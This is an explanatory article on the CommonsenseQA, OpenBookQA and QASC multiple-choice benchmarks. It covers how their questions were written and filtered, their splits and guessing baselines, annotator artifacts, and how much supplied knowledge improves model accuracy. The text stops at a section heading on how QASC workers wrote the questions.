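# The commonsense question answering benchmarks CSQA, OBQA and QASC: what they test and what gains by knowledge-enhanced models show

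## What are CSQA, OBQA and QASC?

CommonsenseQA (CSQA), OpenBookQA (OBQA) and Question Answering via Sentence Composition (QASC) are three collections of multiple-choice questions in English. Researchers in natural language processing use them as benchmarks to compare question answering programs. Most adults find the questions easy, but each is meant to depend on everyday or school-science knowledge that the question leaves out. Groups at Tel-Aviv University and the Allen Institute for AI published the three datasets between 2018 and 2020.

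The CSQA website, Talmor's *Question Answering Challenge Targeting Commonsense Knowledge* (2021), displays the question "Where would I not want a fox?" The options are a hen house, England, mountains, an English hunt and California. To pick the hen house, a reader must know that hens live there and that foxes kill hens.

*Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018), the paper by Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues that introduced OBQA, includes a question that begins "The moon's surface" and has four possible endings: it is smooth all over, has a core of cheese, is filled with lakes, or contains large cavities made by explosions. The dataset provides a science fact for this question, that the moon has many craters, but the reader must already know what a crater is.

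One question in QASC is "what makes the ground shake?" (Khot, Clark and colleagues, 2020, *QASC*). Its eight options include clouds, soil, the sun and the movement of tectonic plates. The answer follows from two facts, that earthquakes shake the ground and that moving plates cause earthquakes. The word "earthquake", which links these facts, appears in neither the question nor the correct option.

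### Why researchers wanted such questions

In 2018, most question answering tests gave the program a passage that contained the answer. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) argued in *COMMONSENSEQA*, the paper that introduced CSQA, that such tests required relatively little outside knowledge. Mihaylov and colleagues made the same criticism, citing analyses in which many of the questions could be answered by word matching or simple paraphrase. Even in a test based on school textbooks, only about 5% of the questions required common knowledge beyond the book.

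Tests designed specifically for common sense did exist, but they were very small, which gave neural networks little to learn from, since they need thousands of examples. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a program must work out what a pronoun refers to in pairs of sentences that differ by a word or a short phrase. Talmor and colleagues knew of about 150 examples. In the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), a program must choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. COPA had 500 questions for development and 500 for testing.

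Larger commonsense collections had begun to appear, but they also had problems. Language models soon reached very high scores on SWAG, a test of what happens next in a described situation. On the Story Cloze Test, where the program chooses an ending for a short story, some models did well by looking only at the endings. Talmor and colleagues therefore wanted a large collection whose wrong options, or distractors, a program could not easily rule out.

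Mihaylov and colleagues modeled OBQA on open-book exams, which test how well students can apply a textbook they have in front of them. Earlier collections of science exam questions also required outside knowledge, but they were not based on a fixed set of facts, and the questions varied widely in style and complexity. OBQA narrowed the task to combining one elementary fact from a small "book" with one or a few simple facts from common knowledge.

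Two years later, Khot and colleagues objected that it was unclear how many further facts a program needed to answer an OBQA question, or whether any existing source contained them. Other tests that required several steps had a different weakness, since the wording of their questions revealed the steps. For example, "Which government position was held by the lead actress of X?" shows that a program must find the actress and then her office, whereas the wording of the question about the shaking ground doesn't show which steps are needed.

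### The three datasets side by side

| | CSQA | OBQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Talmor and colleagues (Tel-Aviv University, Allen Institute for AI) | Mihaylov and colleagues (Allen Institute for AI, Heidelberg University) | Khot and colleagues (Allen Institute for AI, University of Arizona) |
| Year | 2018, enlarged 2019 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Questions | 12,102 | 5,957 | 9,980 |
| Options per question | 5 | 4 | 8 |
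| Score from guessing | 20% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Training / development / test | 9,741 / 1,221 / 1,140 | 4,957 / 500 / 500 | 8,134 / 926 / 920 |
| Source material | ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts | Elementary science facts from the WorldTree corpus | 928 school-science facts and a large web corpus |
| Facts supplied | None that a program is expected to use | 1,326 core facts, with a link from each question to the one behind it | 17 million sentences, with two supporting facts marked for each question |

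Talmor and colleagues report 12,247 CSQA questions in the March 2019 revision of their paper, but the released splits listed in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "commonsense_qa"* add up to 12,102. Tel-Aviv University's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* also gives 12,102 as the total for version 1.11. Neither the paper nor the website explains the missing 145 questions. The paper describes an 80/10/10 division. If the makers first divided all 12,247 questions exactly that way, the released test set is about 85 questions short, the training set about 57 and the development set about 4.

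A third total, 9,500, is the number of questions in version 1.0 of CSQA, which its makers have discontinued. That version had three options per question, so guessing earned 33%. OpenAI's early language model GPT scored 54.8% on version 1.0 and 45.5% on the later questions with five options. Scores in papers from the changeover can therefore be misleading. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) reports a headline accuracy of about 65% on the three-option version, because the five-option one came out shortly before the paper was submitted. The paper also abbreviates the dataset's name to CQA.

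*Complex Sequential Question Answering* introduced an unrelated dataset that is also called CSQA. It contains around 200,000 dialogues with a total of 1.6 million turns. The questions in each dialogue follow on from one another, and a program answers them using a knowledge graph with millions of entries. Scores on the two datasets are not comparable.

### Accuracy, guessing and the three sets of questions

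The usual measure on all three benchmarks is accuracy, the share of questions for which a program picks the right option. Random guessing among k options, one of which is right, scores 1/k on average, so the same accuracy can represent a different level of achievement on each benchmark. An accuracy of 50% is twice the guessing score on OBQA, two and a half times on CSQA and four times on QASC.

Each dataset has three parts. A program learns from the training set, and its developers use the development set (also called the validation set) to choose between versions and settings. They keep the test set for the final measurement, so that the program is scored on questions nobody used to tune it.

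Scores also depend on how the questions are divided between training and test sets. Talmor and colleagues tried two splits of CSQA. One was random. The other kept all questions about the same concept, such as "river", in the same set, so the test contained only new concepts. BERT-Large, a language model from Google, did better on new concepts, scoring 63.6% against 55.9% on the random split. Talmor and colleagues hypothesise that a network memorises the link between a concept and its answer in training, then goes wrong when the same concept returns with a different answer. They made the random split the official one. For QASC, Khot and colleagues instead kept questions based on the same or similar facts together to limit memorisation.

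The answers to the official test questions of CSQA and QASC are not public, so many researchers test on other questions instead. As a result, two papers that report test accuracy on CSQA may have used different questions. *Learning Contextualized Knowledge Structures for Commonsense Reasoning* (2020), for example, uses 1,241 questions from the official CSQA training set as its test set, which leaves 8,500 for training. For QASC, it tests on 920 former training questions. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of multiple-choice benchmarks, uses validation sets for commonsense datasets with hidden test answers.

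### How a language model answers

Most programs in this field are language models, neural networks that estimate how probable a piece of text is. Developers first pretrain the network to predict words in a large body of text. GPT learned to predict the next word, and BERT learned to fill in hidden words. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions.

Pretraining alone gives a language model only a weak ability to answer these questions. Talmor and colleagues took an older model, attached each option in turn to the question, and chose the combination to which the model gave the highest probability. This got 25.3% of the CSQA test questions right, about five points better than guessing.

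Fine-tuning continues the training on questions with known answers. With BERT, the researchers join the question to each option separately, and the network turns every such pair into a score s. For five options, the probability of option i is then

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄) + exp(s₅))

and the model answers with the most probable option. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce −log p for the correct option, which pushes that option's probability up and the others' down. BERT-Large reached its 55.9% on CSQA in this way. Fine-tuning does not account for the whole distance from 25.3%, since BERT is also a different and stronger network.

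Training questions can also come from other tests. Khot and colleagues trained one BERT model on about 97,000 such questions before training it on QASC, and its test accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.5%.

Researchers often use newer models, which can follow instructions, without fine-tuning them. In zero-shot use, the model receives the question, the options and an instruction, but no worked examples. In few-shot use, the prompt also includes a handful of solved questions. *Rule or Story, Which is a Better Commonsense Expression* (2024) includes a zero-shot prompt with the instruction to choose the most suitable answer and reply with its letter. Whether a model was fine-tuned matters when comparing scores. A fine-tuned model has trained on thousands of questions from the same source as the test, and in CSQA ten crowd workers wrote more than 85% of them, so the model can learn the writers' habits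 along with the knowledge. A zero-shot model has had no such training, at least not deliberately.

### Giving a model extra knowledge

A model's weights hold what it learned in training. Researchers can also add facts to its input alongside the question, for example from a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of two entities and a labelled relation between them, such as (gambler, CapableOf, lose money).

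ConceptNet is a free knowledge graph of everyday concepts. According to *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2020), it grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that the MIT Media Lab launched in 1999. Its contents come from crowd workers, experts and games that collect people's word associations. The graph has 49 kinds of relation, some more informative than others. In a sample of 4 million triples, Shen and Kejriwal found that more than a million used RelatedTo, which records that two concepts are connected but not how.

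To use a large store of facts, a system has to find the few that are relevant to the question, a step called retrieval. For a text collection, a common method is to combine the question and one answer option into a search query, rank sentences largely by the words they share with it, and add the top-ranked ones to the model's input. For a graph, the system looks for triples that involve the concepts in the question and the option. Instead of retrieving facts, a system can also have a language model write the extra statements. Rajani and colleagues trained GPT to write a short explanation for each question and passed it to BERT.

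A model that receives extra facts by any of these routes is a knowledge-enhanced model. The unaided model is the same model without those facts, and the difference between their scores is the usual measure of what the facts contributed, provided the two models match in every other respect. Talmor and colleagues gave a reading system called BiDAF++ up to 100 Google search snippets for each option, and it scored 32.0% on CSQA, far below BERT-Large without snippets. They took this as a hint that the snippets held little useful information. But BiDAF++ is an older and weaker network, so its own score without snippets would be needed to tell whether they helped.

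Mihaylov and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison on OBQA. They started with a simple network that matches the question against the options, which scored 50.2%, and extended it to read facts as well. When given the core fact behind each question, this "knowledge-enhanced reader" scored 55.8%, though its results varied by a couple of points between training runs. The gain of between five and six points is an estimate of how much the right fact helps this network when it is supplied directly. A system that has to search for the fact will sometimes retrieve the wrong one.

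## How were the CommonsenseQA questions made, and what do they ask for?

Talmor and colleagues used ConceptNet to choose the concepts for each CSQA question, then paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write the question. The ConceptNet triple behind a question usually isn't enough to answer it, because the same relation also holds for some of the wrong options.

### From the graph to a finished question

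Many of ConceptNet's 32 million triples would make poor questions. The researchers kept 22 relations, dropping vague ones such as RelatedTo and ones such as IsA that earlier language research had already covered well. They also removed triples in which either concept was not in English or was longer than four words, or in which the two concepts were spelled almost the same. This left 236,208 triples. The first concept in each is the question concept, which the question must mention, and the second is a possible answer.

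The researchers then put triples that shared a question concept and a relation into groups of three, so each group had three possible answers. For example, one group has the question concept "river", the relation AtLocation, and the answers waterfall, bridge and valley. The graph yielded about 43,000 groups, far more than the researchers needed.

A worker who received this group had to write one question for each answer, so that the other two would be wrong. For the waterfall, the worker asked where on a river a person could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The bridge question was "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" In the valley question, the speaker is crossing the river with wet feet and a dry body. The triples link the river to all three places, and the worker added the cup, the sunshine and the wet feet. Workers were told not to use words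 closely tied to the answer, such as "open" when the answer was "door", because they would give it away.

The worker added two more distractors to each question. One came from other concepts that have the same relation to the question concept in ConceptNet, and the worker made up the other to look plausible but be easy for a person to rule out. For the waterfall question, these were "pebble" and "mountain", which brought it to five options.

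Two other workers then tried each question, and either chose an answer or marked it as unanswerable. The researchers kept a question if at least one of the two workers answered correctly. This check is lenient, because two people guessing at random among five options would produce at least one right answer 36% of the time. However, the project only accepted writers if at least 75% of their questions passed. Workers wrote 16,242 questions, of which 12,247 were kept, at a cost of $0.33 each. The paper reports that checking removed 15% of the questions, or about 2,400, and does not explain what happened to the other roughly 1,600.

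### Why the distractors are related to the question

To measure how much related distractors matter, Talmor and colleagues replaced the four distractors in each question with random ConceptNet concepts, then trained and tested their models again. BERT-Large scored 92.3%, compared with 55.9% on the real questions. A much simpler network rose from 20.4%, no better than guessing, to 60.6%. When only one option is related to the question, a model can pick it without the commonsense knowledge the question is meant to test.

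Because the distractors are also related to the question concept, simple word association is a poor guide to the answer. Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, counted how often each option appears with the question concept in a million Wikipedia documents. The right answer had the highest count in only 18.2% of questions, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. Other words in a question can still point to the answer, however.

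The same design limits what ConceptNet can contribute. *Improving Commonsense Question Answering by Graph-based Iterative Retrieval over Multiple Knowledge Sources* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of James, who is looking for a good place to buy farmland. ConceptNet has AtLocation links from farmland to three of the options, "midwest", "countryside" and "illinois", so these links don't single out the official answer, "midwest". A person might also hesitate between the three. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) points out that some CSQA questions have several correct or very similar options, partly because the makers wanted difficult distractors.

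ConceptNet can also help in a way that has little to do with common sense. Four of the five options come from the graph, while a worker made up the fifth. On its leaderboard, Tel-Aviv University warns that models using ConceptNet may be able to filter out the worker's distractor, which would leave four options. Guessing would then score 25% instead of 20%. A knowledge-enhanced model could gain this advantage over the unaided model without learning anything useful about foxes or farmland. (Cui and colleagues describe both added distractors as unconnected to the question concept in ConceptNet, but Talmor and colleagues took one of them from the graph.)

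### What knowledge the questions need

The relations used to make the questions roughly indicate their subject matter. AtLocation accounts for 47.3% of the questions, Causes for 17.3%, CapableOf for 9.4% and Antonym for 8.5%. The other 18 relations account for the remaining 17.5%.

These figures describe where the questions came from, which isn't always what they ask. Workers saw the concepts but not the relation between them, so they could connect the concepts in some other way. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" came from an AtLocation triple but is about a social convention. A question from an Antonym triple asks what kind of trip might make up for a very bad flight, and choosing the answer, "first class", depends on knowing something about air travel.

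Chen and colleagues used simple rules to sort the released questions by question word, and counted about 29% as "where" questions, well below AtLocation's 47.3% share. The gap is only a rough sign of how far workers strayed from the relation, since a question can ask about a place without using "where".

Talmor and colleagues took 100 questions from the development set and recorded the kinds of knowledge a person would use to answer each one. Spatial knowledge, meaning what is found near what, came up in 41% of them, with a margin of error of about ten points either way because the sample is small. Cause and effect came up in 23%, as did knowledge of an object's parts. Purposes (18%), membership of a larger class (17%) and social conventions (15%) were also common. The reported average is 1.75 skills per question, but the shares of all nine categories add up to 154%, which would give an average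 of 1.54. The higher figure may count a skill twice when a question uses it twice.

An experiment in *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) also suggests that the relation a question was made from only partly indicates which knowledge helps a model answer it. The researchers turned triples from several knowledge collections into training questions and sorted them into 12 kinds of knowledge. They trained RoBERTa-large, an improved version of BERT, on one kind at a time and tested it on CSQA without any CSQA training. Training on spatial knowledge raised its accuracy from 45.0% to 63.3%, but training on "utility", roughly what things are for, raised it to 67.4%. Even on questions made from Antonym triples, training on utility helped more than training on how things differ.

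The utility and spatial sets are hard to compare fairly because the utility set had about three times as many practice questions, and any practice may teach a model how to handle multiple-choice questions. A set of 304 questions about creation added almost five points, as much as a set of more than 100,000 about words.

### Which questions BERT-Large got wrong

Talmor and colleagues also sorted 100 development questions by what made them easy or hard for BERT-Large. A question could belong to more than one category.

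| Type of question | Share of sample | BERT-Large accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface clues hint at the answer | 35% | 77.7% | Someone who laughs when surprised has a good sense of *humor* (distractor: laughter) |
| Negation or opposites | 7% | 42.8% | A pillow case not in use belongs in a *drawer* (distractor: bedroom) |
| Factual knowledge | 13% | 38.4% | The number of hours in a day is *twenty four* (distractor: week) |
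| The answer is more specific than a distractor | 31% | 35.4% | A well-used toy car is likely to be in a *child's room* (distractor: own home) |
| Two or more conditions must hold | 23% | 23.8% | A traveler can store a book in a *suitcase* (distractor: Library of Congress) |

In some questions, a distractor met one condition but only the right answer met them all. The Library of Congress, for example, stores books but is no use to someone packing for a trip. BERT-Large did little better than guessing on these questions. It did far better when the wording contained a clue, as it did in more than a third of the sample, although the writers had been instructed to avoid such clues. The categories are small, however, and the figure for negation represents three right answers out of seven.

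Talmor and colleagues estimated from BERT-Large's learning curve that the model would reach roughly 75% accuracy with 100,000 training questions, about ten times as many as CSQA provides. Stronger pretrained models needed fewer questions to reach that level. According to results that Chen and colleagues collected, Google's T5 had scored 78.1% on the official test by 2020, still below the human score of 88.9%.

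In *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, Junias and Pacheco (2026) later tested how newer models handle combinations and negation. They took 5,000 CSQA questions, used the language model GPT-4o-mini to write new right and wrong answers, and joined them in pairs. For a question about where Sammy might go to be around people, "Local events AND social venues" is correct because both places are plausible, and "NEITHER quiet retreats NOR empty parks" is correct because neither of its places is.

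Without training on such questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had an F1 score (close to accuracy here) of 82.5 out of 100 on AND questions but 39.6 on NEITHER/NOR questions. The latter was the best score of any model without such training. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 72.2% of ordinary CSQA questions correctly but only 13.9% of NEITHER/NOR questions. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model probably chose plausible places and overlooked the negation.

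These results do not show that the 2018 errors have persisted, because BERT-Large had trouble with conditions in the question, and the conditions are now in the options. Some of the new answers are also doubtful, since human checkers confirmed only 73.6% of the official NEITHER/NOR answers. After fine-tuning, the same LLaMA model scored 89.5 on these questions, so models can learn the format from examples.

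### A few people wrote most of the questions

Ten workers from a group of 122 wrote most of CSQA. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether models pick up the habits of such prolific writers. In their data, the five most prolific writers account for about 70% of CSQA. BERT-base, a smaller version of BERT, was trained to identify the writer from the question and recognized these five with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

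The evidence that such habits inflate scores is mixed. Telling the model who wrote each question raised its accuracy from 53.6% to 55.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Geva and colleagues also tested the model on questions from five groups of less active writers whose questions were not in the training data. Accuracy ranged from 9.5 points lower to 6.5 points higher than on random splits of the same size, and it varied a lot between runs.

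The effect was clearer for the writers who wrote the most questions. Moving a small portion of one such writer's test questions into the training set raised accuracy on that writer's questions by 10 to 20 points. In the official random split, the same people wrote training and test questions, so a fine-tuned model's score probably comes partly from learning their habits.

### The explanations in ECQA

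CSQA gives the right answer to each question but no facts that support it. Talmor and colleagues expected such facts to be hard to find online, since people seldom write down what everyone knows. Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, added explanations in a dataset called ECQA. For each of the 10,962 questions in CSQA's training and development sets, annotators at a private firm saw the right answer and wrote short facts that support it, short facts that count against the other options, and a paragraph combining them.

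One of these questions is "Where is a frisbee in play likely to be?", with the options outside, park, roof, tree and air. The fact supporting "air" is that a frisbee is a plastic disc designed to skim through the air in an outdoor game. A frisbee in play can also be outside or in a park, but the facts against those options are that it can be there at any time, even when nobody is playing. "Air" is the correct answer because it fits the words "in play" best. A program that only checked whether each option was possible could not identify the correct answer.

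On average, an explanation contains 2.05 facts for the right option and 4.26 against the wrong ones. The second number is higher partly because annotators were asked for at least one fact per option, and so at least four against the wrong options. Some of these are hardly facts. For a question about what people do early in the day, the annotator wrote only that "skydive" is an irrelevant answer. The average of about two supporting facts is more informative, and it fits the earlier finding that many questions require more than one kind of knowledge. Annotators marked only 32 questions as ambiguous, but they already knew the official answer, which makes other reasonable answers easier to overlook.

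Aggarwal and colleagues also tested how well a program could find these facts in a collection of about 64,000 that included them all. A standard word-matching search achieved an F1 score of 25.6%, and a retrieval model trained on ECQA reached 49.7%. The trained model's input also included the correct option, which a question answering system would not have.

A model that improves when given ECQA's explanations may not be using knowledge better, because the explanations often give away the answer. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge 120 of them. The judges found that 83.3% gave away the answer and that 85.8% contained useful background knowledge, compared with 30.0% of the explanations that Rajani and colleagues had collected earlier for the same questions. In another test with 100 questions, people who saw the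 options and the explanation but not the question picked the right answer 78% of the time. Sun and colleagues also noticed that the explanations always discuss the correct option first, so a model could learn to choose whichever option the explanation mentions first.

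## What does OpenBookQA supply, and what must a model add?

OBQA supplies a "book" of 1,326 science facts. Each question applies one of these, its core fact, to a case the book does not mention. As in an open-book exam, a model has to find that fact and use everyday knowledge to connect it to the case.

Mihaylov and colleagues took the book's facts from WorldTree, a collection of explanations for elementary science questions. They started with the 2,287 facts that WorldTree's makers had marked as central to at least one explanation, and kept those that seemed general enough to apply in several situations. Each fact is the basis for four or five questions on average.

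### A worked example

One question asks, "Which of these would let the most heat travel through?" The options are a new pair of jeans, a steel spoon in a cafeteria, a cotton candy at a store and a Calvin Klein cotton hat. The core fact is that metal is a thermal conductor. Neither "metal" nor "thermal conductor" appears in the question or the options, so this fact alone does not point to the spoon. Mihaylov and colleagues list two missing facts, which complete the chain:

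1. Steel is a metal (missing fact).
2. Metal is a thermal conductor (core fact), so the steel spoon is one too.
3. Heat travels through a thermal conductor (missing fact), so it travels through the spoon.

The question also asks which option lets the *most* heat through. Strictly, a reader must know that steel conducts heat better than denim, cotton and spun sugar, and none of the three facts covers that. A model can skip the comparison and choose the only option that the chain of facts links to the question.

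### Writing and filtering the questions

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the questions. Each received a random core fact and thought of a second, commonly known fact that combined with it to give a new statement. The worker turned that statement into a question, added three wrong options, and recorded the second fact.

Software then checked for negation words such as "not" and "except", and required the options to be either all short (three words at most) or all longer. The cafeteria and the store in the spoon question don't affect the answer, and the writer may have added them to meet this length rule.

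Next, the worker tested the question on two programs. One searched a text collection for sentences that supported an option (a retrieval solver), and the other chose options by word association. If either program answered correctly, or if the top three retrieved sentences were enough to answer the question, the worker had to revise the question and test it again.

Five other workers then answered the question, and the researchers kept it if at least four were right. This check is much stricter than CSQA's. Random guessing would get an OBQA question through about 1.6% of the time, compared with 36% for a CSQA question. Of 8,140 questions, 2,183 failed. The researchers also shuffled the options, because writers had put the right answer first in 69% of the questions.

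Finally, an in-house expert screened the development and test questions. The finished dataset has 5,957 questions, the same number that passed the workers' check, so any that the expert rejected may have ended up in the training set.

Some early OBQA scores are low partly because the two filtering programs were used to select the questions. With its usual text collection, the retrieval solver scores 0% by design. TupleInference, an older science question answering system that also relies on word overlap, scored 17.9%, which is worse than guessing, and 26.6% when given the book. For the same reason, a knowledge-enhanced model that searches a similar text collection by simple word matching is likely to find sentences that favor a wrong option.

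### What kinds of facts are missing

Mihaylov and colleagues examined 100 training questions and wrote down the extra knowledge that each one required. They found that 21% did not need the core fact. One of these asks what clouds are like on a rainy day (answer: gray). Its writer had started from the fact that clouds produce rain, which does not help to choose between gray, white, low and small. With a sample of this size, the true share in the training set could plausibly be from 13% to 29%. It may be lower in the test set, which the expert screened.

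The other 79 questions needed 1.16 further facts on average. Properties of objects and class membership were the most common kinds in this group:

| Kind of missing fact | Share of the 79 questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property of an object | 29% | A belt buckle is made of metal |
| Class membership | 20% | Granite is a rock |
| Definition | 18% | A telescope uses mirrors to view objects |
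| Other basic science | 18% | Squirrels eat nuts |
| Cause and effect | 11% | Lemon juice makes milk break down |
| Anything else | 14% | Japan often has earthquakes |

These facts are simple, and Mihaylov and colleagues expected most of them to be easy to find in a knowledge graph or text collection. Knowing which fact to look for is harder. In *What's Missing*, Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2019) studied where the missing facts belong in the chain. In their sample of 75 questions, 86% needed a fact linking the core fact to the answer, such as "steel is a metal", and 44% needed a fact linking the question to the core fact. For example, a reader who is asked what makes Kool-Aid disappear must know that it is a liquid to see that a core fact about liquids is relevant. At least 30% of the questions needed both kinds of link.

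Wrong options can also be linked to the core fact. In a simplified example from Khot and colleagues, the question is what can cause liquid to disappear, and the core fact is that a liquid that disappears has probably evaporated. "Heat" is correct because heat causes evaporation. Evaporation also leads to rainfall, but that does not mean rainfall makes liquid disappear. A model that only checked whether an option was connected to evaporation could choose either "heat" or "rainfall".

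### Giving a model the right facts

Mihaylov and colleagues' knowledge-enhanced reader, which received the core fact directly, is a network that turns the question, each option and each fact into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If r is the vector for the question or an option, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the vectors for the facts, the network computes

k = (f₁ · r) f₁ + (f₂ · r) f₂ + …

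r′ = (r + k) / 2

Facts that are more similar to the text have a larger dot product f · r, so they contribute more to the new vector r′. The network then compares the question with each option in nine ways, using r, k and r′, and chooses the option with the highest weighted total. It does not build an explicit chain like the one for the spoon.

The table gives average accuracy over five training runs. The figure after ± is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the runs differed.

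| Facts given to the network | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% ± 1.2 | 50.2% ± 0.9 |
| Core fact | 63.0% ± 2.3 | 55.8% ± 2.3 |
| Core fact and WordNet | 57.6% ± 1.4 | 56.3% ± 1.3 |
| Core fact and ConceptNet | 57.0% ± 1.6 | 53.7% ± 1.5 |
| Core fact and the writer's second fact | 80.2% ± 1.1 | 76.9% ± 0.7 |

Without added facts, no network in this comparison scored above 50.2%, and one that saw only the answer options reached that score. The researchers typically let networks with facts train for up to 60 passes through the data and the others for up to 30, so the two groups are not perfectly matched. In both cases, training ended early if development accuracy stopped improving.

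WordNet is a database of word meanings and of relations such as class membership, so it should contain many of the missing links. Adding it raised the test score by half a point, less than the variation between runs, and lowered the development score by more than five points. When Khot and colleagues trained the same readers again, the test score was 55.84% with WordNet and 55.80% without it.

ConceptNet lowered the score in both studies. Mihaylov and colleagues suggested that it might be a poor source for these questions, or that only some of its relations were useful. They used only the part that comes from Open Mind Common Sense and retrieved facts by word matching. Khot and colleagues obtained better results from the same part with GapQA, a system that picks out a key phrase in the core fact, such as "metal", and searches for facts that connect it to each option. With the core fact supplied,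 GapQA scored 60.9% on test questions with short answers, while the earlier reader scored 49.7%. GapQA had also learned from human annotations of the missing links, but the result suggests that ConceptNet was not the only problem.

Mihaylov's doctoral thesis *Knowledge-Enhanced Neural Networks for Machine Reading Comprehension*, submitted in 2021, reports that when the reader had to find the core fact in the book on its own, it scored 51.2% with the book and ConceptNet and 50.6% with the book and WordNet. Almost all of the gain from being given the core fact disappeared.

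### Why the second fact helps so much

Adding the question writer's second fact to the core fact raised the score by 21 points. Mihaylov and colleagues concluded that better retrieval should help on OBQA, which is reasonable if a search can find facts as useful as these. But the writers already knew the answer when they recorded their second facts, and some of those facts reveal it.

One question asks what frilled sharks and angler fish are called because they live far beneath the ocean's surface. The right option is "deep sea animals", and the second fact is that angler fish and frilled sharks are deep sea animals. Another question asks which of these a hawk in the desert might occasionally eat: a coyote, reptile, bat or scorpion. The core fact is that hawks eat lizards, but the worker's second fact is that hawks hunt reptiles that live in the desert. Khot and colleagues point out that this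 second fact alone is enough to answer the question.

The reader's design could make such facts especially helpful. If a fact resembles both the question and one option, the network adds a similar vector to each, which makes them a closer match. It can then choose the right option without combining the second fact with the core fact. Mihaylov and colleagues do not report a score for the second fact alone, so it is unclear how much of the 21 points came from combining the two.

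Other second facts are incomplete or only distantly related to the question, which may have lowered the score. In one development question, the model must pick an example of data collection, and the correct answer appears to be "speaking with a witness". The two facts are that measuring is an example of collecting data and that people use interviews to collect data. The model still has to know that speaking with a witness is a kind of interview. The network instead chose "deleting case files on the computer", with more than 99% confidence. Mihaylov and colleagues warn against treating the second facts as gold facts, so the 76.9% is neither an upper limit on what knowledge can achieve nor a measure of reasoning alone.

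### Results with a stronger network

Banerjee, Pal and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with BERT-Large in *Careful Selection of Knowledge to solve Open Book Question Answering*. The model scored 74.4% with the core fact and 92.0%, about the same as people, with both facts. A BERT-Large model on the public leaderboard had scored 60.4% without added facts. Much of the shortfall in 2018 therefore came from the weaker network rather than gaps in the facts.

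BERT-Large may have reached 92.0% by looking up answers in the second facts rather than by combining the facts. Banerjee and colleagues observed that BERT is good at finding an answer in a passage, which it can do when a second fact names the answer. The model had no chance to learn the habits of the people who wrote the second facts, because Banerjee and colleagues had trained it on passages from the book that did not include them.

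When Banerjee and colleagues' system had to find its own facts, its best score was 72.0%. Finding the core fact was only part of the problem. When the system retrieved two facts from the book for each answer option, the right core fact was among those retrieved for the correct answer in 293 of 500 questions, and accuracy was 66.2%. With ten facts per option, the core fact was retrieved in 405 questions, but accuracy fell to 65.2%. The extra facts probably distracted the network about as often as they helped. The team attributed around 85% of the system's errors to distracting facts or failed searches.

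### Answering without the book

Some evaluations leave out the book of core facts. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a comparison of language models on many tests, describes its OBQA input as a question and four options. Its sample input is the steel spoon question, without the fact about metal. A model tested this way must rely on what it learned in training, or on cues in the options, for both the core fact and the everyday one.

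Newer models also leave less room for improvement. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), Mistral-Large answered 89.4% of OBQA questions correctly, so extra facts could add at most 10.6 points. A gain on OBQA is hard to interpret unless the researchers state whether the model received the core fact, had to search for it, or had no book. According to the instructions released with the dataset's code, reproduced on ecosyste.ms, access to the core fact is a hypothetical setting, and a full OBQA model should not rely on it.

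## How does QASC make a model combine two facts?

Khot and colleagues built each QASC question from two sentences that share an idea, and left that idea out of the question. One question asks what "differential heating of air", which means warming some parts of the air more than others, can be harnessed for. The answer is electricity production, and it follows from two facts:

1. Differential heating of air produces wind.
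2. Wind is used for producing electricity.

Neither the question nor the correct option contains the word "wind". The second fact also shares no words with the question, so a search based on the question alone is unlikely to find it. However, QASC includes both facts in the collection that comes with the dataset and marks them as the question's gold facts, meaning the facts that support the right answer. OBQA does not guarantee that both facts are supplied and marked in this way.

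### The pattern behind the questions

Khot and colleagues describe the general form of a QASC question with three relations:

r_S(x, y) and r_L(y, z) ⇒ r_Q(x, z)

In the example, x is differential heating of air, y is wind and z is electricity production. The relation r_S is "produces", r_L is "used for" and r_Q is "harnessed for". If x produces y and y is used for z, then x can be harnessed for z. The question gives x and r_Q, and each option is a candidate for z. The model has to work out y and the other two relations.

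The same question would be easier to break down if it read "What can something produced by differential heating of air be used for?" This version states both relations, so a program can first look up what differential heating produces and then what that is used for. The question about the lead actress who held a government position can be broken down the same way.

The wording of a QASC question doesn't reveal which two relations to combine, because different pairs can lead to the same relation. For example, two of its questions both ask what causes something, but their answers combine different relations. In the first, transplanted organs can trigger an immune response because they carry antigens, which trigger immune responses. This combines a location with a cause. In the second, carbon dioxide in groundwater can form caverns because it creates carbonic acid, which dissolves limestone.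 This combines two causes.

These combinations also don't follow strict rules of logic. *Learning to Explain* (Jhamtani and Clark, 2020) gives two arguments with the same form. Cells contain nuclei and proteins are in cells, so a person may accept that proteins are in nuclei. Smog contains ozone and particulates are in smog, but particulates are not in ozone. A model therefore needs some knowledge of the subject to judge whether two facts support a conclusion, even when it is given both facts.

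### How workers wrote the questions

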